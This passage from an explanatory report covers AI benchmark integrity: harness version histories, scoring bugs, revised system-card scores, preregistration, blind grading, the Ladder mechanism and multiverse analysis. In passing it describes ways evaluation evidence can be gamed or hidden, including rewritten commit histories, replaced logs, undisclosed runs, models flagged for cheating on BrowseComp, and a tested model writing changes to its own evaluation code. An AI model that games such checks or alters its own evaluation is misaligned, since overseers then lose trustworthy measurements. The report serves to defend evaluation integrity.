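- Version 2.0.2, on the same day, added Claude Code and Codex as scaffolds, gave newer OpenAI models different tools, and fixed the counting of Google models' reasoning tokens.
- Version 2.0.3, on March 6, tidied the code that supplies tools to those OpenAI models.

A verifier can test these predictions. Epoch's reason for 2.0.2 is that the changes didn't apply to any model it had already evaluated, so she would look for Google models in the run logs from February 12 and 13. The counting error could matter even for a model that never came near its token limit, because Epoch's scaffold shows the model how many tokens it has left after every turn, and a wrong count changes what the model reads. For the Inspect upgrade, she could read the changes between the two releases and rerun one model. Many changes in Inspect can't affect this benchmark.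 For example, a correction to the order of text and images makes no difference to software tasks that contain only text.

### Ordinary changes are frequent

Nearly every team makes changes after seeing a result, so that alone gives a verifier little reason for suspicion. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 16,560 issues that users and developers had raised about 57 open-source harnesses, including bug reports, feature requests and questions. Errors in scoring and similar calculations made up 8.3%, or nearly 1,400 issues.

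These errors often produced plausible scores and no error message. One function meant to measure the overlap between two image regions ignored false positives, so it calculated a different statistic. A harness for a bias test always treated certain answers as "unknown" and misclassified more than 8,000 answers when somebody used it with a different dataset. Another harness gave Llama 3.1 8B almost perfect marks for summarization until a user compared them with published results. In that case, a surprising score was a good reason to look for a bug. Only five of the 57 harnesses could warn users when a score dropped between runs.

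The study counts issues but doesn't measure how much each one changed a score. It also covers only popular projects, which have more users to report problems. Even so, it suggests that if a harness has no corrections in its history, the more likely reason is that few people used it, rather than that it had few errors.

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe the same kind of repeated changes to a harness they built. They revised its output format 13 times in five weeks, each time to record something new that they wanted to analyse. All the revisions were post hoc, but none was an attempt to improve a score. They still recommend labelling every version, because an analysis script can otherwise compare results from incompatible formats without warning.

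They also found a mismatch between two parts of the harness that made it record every failed script as a success. Neither their tests nor reading the output revealed the mismatch, so they had to search the database to find it. This is only one harness, but large projects change quickly too. AISI published 11 releases of Inspect between October 6 and October 31, 2026.

Most changes follow some result, so a verifier learns more from the pattern across many changes than from the timing of any one. Suppose a developer made 12 grading fixes and all 12 helped its own model relative to its rivals. If each fix were equally likely to help either side, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. But the pattern is much weaker evidence of dishonesty than of a one-sided search for errors, because an honest developer who mainly checked its own model's failures would produce the same pattern.

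### What the history leaves out

Developers often try out a harness informally before the official runs, and they may not keep the logs. Routine cleanup can also delete evidence. Since October 2026, an Inspect option that cleans up after batches of retries has also removed logs left by its own interrupted attempts. In the same release, Inspect began recording the IDs that model providers assign to requests. If a developer tested a rival's model, a verifier could use these IDs to ask the model's provider to confirm that a run took place, and perhaps whether the same account made other runs that the developer hasn't disclosed. When a developer tests its own model, it holds both the harness logs and the provider's records.

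The public code may also differ from the copy a developer uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a result from the company's internal version of ECI, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. A day after release, Anthropic changed the wording to distinguish this version from the public leaderboard. A verifier who read only the public version's history could have missed changes that affected Anthropic's figure.

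Git also allows a developer to rewrite old commits. Each commit's identifier depends on its content and on the commit before it, so altering one changes the identifiers of all the commits that follow. A verifier can detect the change if she has an earlier copy or a run log with the old identifiers that the developer couldn't have altered. Inspect's logs are ordinary files, and AISI warns in its documentation that whoever writes a log controls every field in it. Inspect's editing functions keep the earlier scores, but they don't stop anyone from replacing the file.

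A model's provider can change what a harness tests without changing the harness. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how some requests to Claude Fable 5 triggered its safeguards and were answered by Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In Claude Code, only a separate event in the log showed the switch, so evaluators had to search for it. Through the API, which most evaluators used, the same requests ended in refusals unless the evaluator turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Inspect's logs now have a field for such substitutions. If a provider quietly updates a model under the same name, the evaluator's records may show no trace of the change.

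Decisions to do nothing rarely appear in a harness's version history. A tester who notices the grader passing wrong answers and leaves it alone makes no commit. Closed bug reports and rejected proposals may show some of these decisions, but a verifier will usually learn more by checking a random sample of the stored passes and failures.

The history can't establish motive. In the invented example, the developer may honestly have wanted to stop cutting agents off, and may then have run out of time to retest B. The comparison is unfair either way, so the verifier doesn't need to determine the motive.

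It is also becoming harder to tell who wrote a change. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A commit may carry the name of an engineer who approved the change, even though the tested model wrote it.

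### What developers disclose

Anthropic adds dated changelogs to its system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its test results. The Opus 4.6 card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 both list scores that the company revised after improving its search for cheating. The revisions cover Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web:

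| Model and test | Original score | Revised score | Newly flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp, single agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 |
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp, single agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 |

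The revisions are small, and all of them lowered Anthropic's own scores. The company published each old score beside the new one, with the reason for the change. An earlier copy of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 has a changelog that ends on February 10, before the regrading, so a reader with both copies can check the later entries.

Anthropic marked the flagged single-agent BrowseComp answers wrong without rerunning the problems. For the multi-agent tests, it blocked the leaked material and reran the flagged problems, and 13 of the 22 answers were still correct. Some of the single-agent answers would probably have been correct on a rerun too, so those revised scores may be slightly low. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up for each model, so its scores for other set-ups may still include answers like the flagged ones.

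The entries are detailed enough for a reader to find a small inconsistency. Nine single-agent answers were worth 0.71 points for Sonnet 4.6, or about 0.08 points each. In the multi-agent test, five of the 11 flagged answers remained correct, so the score should have fallen by six answers, or 0.47 points. It fell by 0.55 points, or seven answers. A verifier with the run logs could find the seventh answer.

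The Opus 4.6 card also reports some alternatives to its main results. Adding a paragraph of advice to the prompt raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 81.4%, but Anthropic kept the lower figure in its summary table. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the card gives GPT-5.2-Codex's score under both Terminus-2 (57.5%) and OpenAI's own scaffold (64.7%), and the table uses the higher one. The card leaves out the airline part of τ²-bench because the benchmark's maintainers hadn't yet fixed loopholes Anthropic described in its previous system card. The Opus 4.6 card doesn't include a full history of the prompts and scaffolds Anthropic tried.

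Readers depend on accurate descriptions of the set-up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 named the wrong effort setting for the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business. Anthropic corrected the card two days after releasing the model. Anyone following the card to reproduce the result in those two days would have used the wrong setting.

*Section 6*, an unofficial summary of Claude Mythos Preview's model card, gives the model's Terminal-Bench 2.0 score as 82%. The score was 92.1% with corrected tasks and a four-hour time limit. We can't tell from these two scores how much of the increase came from the corrections and how much from the extra time.

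### What the EU's code of practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them. In July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice to help companies comply. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of models that pose systemic risk.

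For those models, the Act requires providers to describe in detail how they evaluated the model, including the results. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* places this duty under Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter. Companies that sign the code must also keep detailed records of their safety and risk management work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

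A regulator could reasonably read "detailed records" to include commits and run logs. But a company could also describe its final evaluations thoroughly and keep no record of the prompts and graders it tried first. METR (2025) wrote an example safety framework based on the code, with sections on record keeping and reproducible evaluations. The example's changelog covers revisions to the framework itself, so a company could copy the example and still have no history of its harness.

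Outside researchers may get less information than regulators, because the code asks companies to publish only high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when publishing them is needed to reduce risks.

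## Fixing choices in advance and reporting the alternatives

A version history helps an outsider reconstruct a tester's choices. Testers can make this easier by recording their choices, with a date, before they see any results. Psychologists call this preregistration, and many adopted it after finding that a large share of published results didn't replicate. Testers can also report the score under every reasonable set of choices, so readers don't have to trust the testers to pick a fair one.

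### What a plan would fix

Vaccaro proposes preregistration for experiments in which AI agents replace human subjects, such as her tests of anchoring. She lists 31 choices that a researcher could adjust after seeing results, from the model version and memory settings to the handling of refusals and the statistical test. She considers ordinary benchmarks less open to such adjustments because their tasks and metrics are fixed. That is true of a multiple-choice test, but someone testing an agent also chooses a scaffold, a budget and often a grader, so most of her list applies there too.

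Her template asks for exact versions and the full text of every prompt, since a summary leaves room for later changes. Take the hypothetical rule that a model needs extra safeguards if it can solve half of 100 hacking tasks. A plan for that test might contain these entries:

| Choice | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact checkpoint, its sampling settings and the dates of access |
| Prompts | The full text of every prompt, including worked examples |
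| Scaffold | A commit identifier, which fixes the tools and the handling of long histories |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per attempt, with one restart if the logs confirm a machine fault |
| Grader | Test code at a stated commit, or the exact judge model and its prompt |
| Exclusions | Only tasks whose reference solution fails before any model attempts them |
| Analysis | The average of three attempts per task, with a standard error calculated across tasks |
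| Threshold | Safeguards apply at a score of 45% or more, to allow for noise |
| Amendments | Who may approve a change, and what they must record |

The analysis entry has to state what counts as an independent observation. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared ways of reviewing code on eight cases, with three runs of each. One difference had a p-value of 0.017 when the analysis treated all 24 runs as independent, but 0.0625 when it accounted for similarity between runs of the same case. A tester who could choose between these analyses after seeing the results could decide whether the difference was significant at the usual 5% level.

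Testers can't write a workable plan without trying the harness first. In Vaccaro's template, researchers therefore report how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether the results influenced the plan. They can also make changes that depend on results if they state the rule in advance. In one of her examples, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%.

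Such a rule would have prevented the unfair comparison between models A and B in the invented version history. Suppose the developer had registered a plan to raise the message limit and rerun every model if any model reached the limit in more than 5% of its attempts. A reached it in 7.5% and B in 9%, so the developer would have had to rerun both.

Testers won't foresee every problem, so the plan needs a procedure for amendments. For each amendment, they should record the date, what changed, why, and which results they had already seen. If the original evaluation procedure still works, they should run that too and publish both scores. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) lists two departures from its plan. The researchers had left a planned comparison out of their program and calculated a planned measure for only some of the results, so they added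 the missing analyses after their runs. An appendix to *Decided or Open?* (2026), a study of automatic program repair, gives the status of every analysis, and the researchers acknowledge that they designed some of their checks after seeing results.

### Registering a study for a model that doesn't exist yet

A date on a plan proves that the plan existed by then, but the researcher may already have run the experiment in private. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around this for studies that use a language model to label data. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The researcher can't have tuned the procedure to that model because it didn't exist when the procedure was registered.

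They evaluated the protocol on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews were written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was presumably 0%. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No one had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time. A researcher hoping to show that a diet programme worked would want the models to pick the second day more often.

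Thomas and colleagues didn't search for the most misleading prompt. They ran 11 set configurations on each of 20 models. Some used neutral wording with different sampling settings, some presented ten items at once, and some nudged the model, for example by describing the second day as a follow-up on which people might have made healthier choices. They counted a false finding whenever the result was at least 3 percentage points above the true value, then checked whether the same configuration also produced one on the next model released:

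| Task | True value | False findings | Survived the change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 0% | 23 | 6 (26%) |
| Food diaries | 50% | 44 | 12 (27%) |

They also followed their protocol. They registered the study on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced false findings on the previous model, and one of them did so again on Grok 4.20.

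Roughly three-quarters of the false findings therefore disappeared, but many of them were probably due to chance. A model guessing at random on 100 food diaries would score at least 53% about 31% of the time. In the published results, 24% of the usable combinations of model and configuration (44 of 184) scored that high. So a configuration that had produced a false finding on one model was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next. Only two of the 184 reached 59%, the level a conventional one-sided test would require.

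The peer reviews give clearer evidence that some tuning carries over from one model to the next. Of the combinations that had produced a false finding on the previous model, 26% produced one again, compared with 12% of all combinations. Four of the six that did so again came from prompts that presented ten reviews at once, which produced false findings on several models in a row. A researcher who searched hundreds of prompts might find others that transfer just as well.

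The protocol also worked in some further checks. When the simulated researcher registered the configuration that had misled the latest model most, or the one that had misled the most models so far, at least 60% of false findings still disappeared. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the food diaries to create a real effect, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. Waiting without registering would give much less protection, because four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false finding under at least one configuration.

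A developer about to release a model can't use the protocol as it stands. Thomas and colleagues use the model as a measuring instrument, so they can substitute a newer one, but the developer needs a score for this particular model. Several adaptations seem possible. An outside evaluator could freeze its harness using public models and run it unchanged on the next release, although the frozen harness might suit the new model badly and understate what it can do. A developer could register its plan before training finishes, but it would have to disclose any tests of earlier checkpoints. If a language model grades the answers, the plan could specify the first eligible judge released after registration, and the testers would check that judge against human graders.

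The closest equivalent for a developer is probably to register its plan and then have somebody else write new test tasks. These tasks serve the same purpose as the unreleased model, since nobody can have tuned the harness to them.

### Deciding on fixes without seeing the score

Some decisions have to wait until after the runs, such as whether the grader wrongly rejected an answer, but testers can still make them blind. A colleague removes the models' names, mixes passes with failures, and gives the reviewers each answer with the task description but without the grader's verdict. This prevents the reviewers from checking one model's failures more leniently. They record all their decisions before anyone calculates a new score.

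Researchers in other fields already work this way. For *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), the researchers registered three comparisons covering 1,885 pairs of outputs and didn't look at any results until they had all the votes. They also checked whether the blinded rater favoured one side of the screen or changed standards over time. In the clinical study, the researchers froze the models' replies before extracting the answers, and extracted the answers before judging them, so knowing the verdicts couldn't influence how they read an unclear reply.

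Blinding fails if the reviewer can find the result elsewhere. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a prompt that withheld a report's figures from an automated reviewer but named two files that contained them. The researchers concluded that the reviewer's agreement with an earlier, unblinded review established nothing. In an AI evaluation, folder names, logs and an agent's writing style can all reveal which model produced the output. Whoever prepares the material has to remove these clues where possible and keep the reviewers out of the original files.

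### Limiting what repeated scoring reveals

Organizers of machine-learning contests also have to protect a test set from repeated use, because contestants can submit many entries to a public leaderboard and learn from each score.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much a contestant could raise their score without any skill. Suppose the contest is to guess hidden yes-or-no labels for n items. The contestant submits k random lists of guesses and keeps those that score above 50%. The kept lists are slightly better than chance, so a majority vote among them on each item scores even higher. The gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), but the combined list is no better than chance on other items.

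Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If 1,000 equally good entries arrive in random order, only seven or eight set a new record on average, so the contestant learns little about the hidden labels. They prove that the error in the best score shown is at most proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of test examples, so the bound rises very slowly as entries are added.

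One version of the mechanism sets the margin automatically at s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new entry and the best previous entry, and n is the number of items. Suppose a developer tests a new scaffold on 500 tasks, and it changes the outcome on 10% of them. Then s is about 0.32 and the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. The developer sees a new score only if the scaffold solves at least eight more tasks in total than the best previous entry, so a smaller gain stays hidden even if it is real.

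In a simulated attack with 4,000 hidden labels, an ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the attacker's performance, but the Ladder was off only slightly. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 entries from a real contest, and the rankings barely changed. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker for a benchmark of the usual size. With 50 versions and 500 tasks, the formula gives an error bound of about 20 percentage points if the constant is 1, so the case for using the Ladder there rests on the experiments.

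An outside body would have to hold the test tasks, run each scaffold and return only the permitted score, because a developer that runs the harness itself sees every outcome and can read the agents' transcripts, which would reveal far more than a score. Contestants can also evade the limit by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the outside body should treat all of a company's teams as one contestant. The Ladder doesn't help with a danger test if the developer wants a low score, since the developer can stop improving the scaffold.

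### Reporting every defensible version

In a multiverse analysis, the tester calculates the result under every defensible combination of choices and reports the spread. With two prompts, two message limits, two graders and three treatments of cheating, there are 24 versions. Only the prompts and limits require separate runs, so the tester can produce all 24 from four sets of runs. If model A beats model B in 23 versions, the lead doesn't depend on one convenient choice. If A leads in only 13, the choice of headline version could have put either model ahead. METR's alternative fits for Claude Opus 4.6 were a small multiverse.

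The approach also works when some verdicts are missing. In *Decided or Open?*, 3.9% of the proposed software repairs had no verdict on whether they were correct. Counting these as incorrect, as is usual, would have given a new method leads of 1.0, 1.8 and 3.1 points over three close competitors. When the researchers allowed for either verdict on each missing case, they couldn't tell which method was better in any of the three comparisons.

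A tester can still bias a multiverse by leaving out versions that give unwelcome results. Vaccaro therefore suggests registering the whole set in advance, with a rule for combining the results, such as an average or the worst case. The worst case is a natural choice for a danger test, because an attacker may need only one good scaffold. The highest score is then subject to the winner's curse, so the tester should run that version again on new tasks.

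Miao and colleagues used AI agents to build a multiverse. For their question about immigration and the welfare state, they pooled analyses from agents told to favour immigration, oppose it or take no position. Of more than 6,000 analyses, 4,392 passed an AI review for major errors. Among these, 71% of the estimated effects were negative and the rest were positive. The middle 95% of estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so estimates varied much more with the choice of analysis than with the sample of people.

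They then defined an "m-value" for how unusual a reported result is among these analyses:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

A result with an m-value below 0.05 is among the most extreme 5% of results in the agents' collection. Of 897 analyses by 42 human teams that had studied the same data, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the teams' analyses were random draws from that collection. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results.

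Selective reporting would produce this pattern. But about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried, which could explain some of the excess. An unusual result may also be correct. If 20 versions of an evaluation use a faulty grader and another uses the corrected one, the accurate score will look extreme.

The collection of analyses cost about $100. Miao and colleagues suggest using the method for AI evaluations too. Rescoring stored outputs in thousands of ways would be similarly cheap, but rerunning an agent on a long benchmark under each combination of settings would cost far more.

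Their agents varied seven kinds of choice that the researchers had listed beforehand, so the multiverse could miss choices that nobody had thought to list. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) start from finished analyses instead. They use language models to read the code, pick out each decision and group the alternatives. They applied this method to 204 analyses by AI agents and 19 by human teams, all on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin.

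ForkSCOPE found 317 points at which the analyses could differ. At 17 of these, at least a quarter of the analyses faced the choice and split substantially between the options. About 60% of the most common decision points were missing from a list that earlier researchers had used for the same AI analyses. Between 7 and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, though this figure is uncertain because it roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues used a different model to read the analyses. The total of 317 also varied between runs, but every point reached by more than ten analyses in one full run also appeared in the other.

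The same technique might find undocumented choices in evaluation harnesses, such as how much of a long output the agent sees. Balaji and colleagues have tried it on only one research question, so its performance on harness code is unknown.

### Who decides which versions are defensible

Miao and colleagues used an AI reviewer to decide which analyses were defensible, and people with doctoral-level training in statistics checked a sample of 40. A majority of these people accepted 31 of the analyses, and the AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so whether an analysis is defensible is partly a matter of opinion, and stricter reviewers would produce a narrower multiverse.

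In ForkSCOPE, a person decides which options are acceptable. The software shows where the analyses differ and how much each decision matters overall, but hides which option would raise or lower the result. This makes it harder for the person to reject an option because they dislike its result.

A developer has a stake in which versions of an evaluation count, so it shouldn't decide alone. An outside evaluator could list the versions before any scores exist, and each developer could propose ones that suit its own model. The list should also depend on the claim the scores are meant to support. A budget of 1 million tokens may be reasonable for a score meant to guide customers, but not for a claim that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack.

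### Objections to fixing choices in advance

A fixed procedure can fail on new models. In Thomas and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave no usable results under any of the 11 configurations on either task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave none on the food diaries. A researcher following their protocol would move on to the next eligible model, but a developer can't do that. The developer's plan could instead allow any repair needed to get valid answers, if the testers make it on development tasks before scoring the test tasks. Later repairs would need an amendment.

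Plans can also be too vague to constrain later choices. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz, 2026) cites a comparison of 300 psychology papers with their registered plans, which found that the plans often lacked detail and that researchers frequently departed from them without telling readers. An observer of a Dutch medical trial found that the researchers had made some decisions without noticing that there were alternatives, so they could not have registered those decisions in advance. AI testers have an advantage because a commit identifier fixes thousands of software details that nobody would think to write down, though it doesn't fix how people will classify an ambiguous run.

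Maziarz mainly objects that even a perfect plan leaves the researcher's incentives unchanged. A researcher who needs a novel finding can use what they already know to register a design likely to produce one, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". The sponsor of a drug trial, for example, might enrol only the patients most likely to benefit. Similarly, an AI developer that knows its model gains more from a large token budget than rival models do could register a large budget. The comparison would then favour its model even though the developer followed its plan exactly.

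Preregistration can't prevent this, but it lets readers see the choice and ask for the comparison at another budget. Its defenders argue that this openness is its main purpose. According to Maziarz, the psychologist Daniël Lakens holds that a registered plan lets others judge whether a test could have shown the prediction to be wrong. Some departures from a plan improve a study, and readers can assess them if they know what the plan was.

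Mark Rubin, another critic whom Maziarz cites, replies that a plan helps readers judge a test in this way only if the researchers are not allowed to depart from it. This objection is weaker in AI testing, because testers can often run both the original and the amended procedure. If the model scores 44% on the hacking test under the registered plan and 52% after a repair to the scaffold, readers can see that the repair moved the model past the 50% level, and they can examine the repair.
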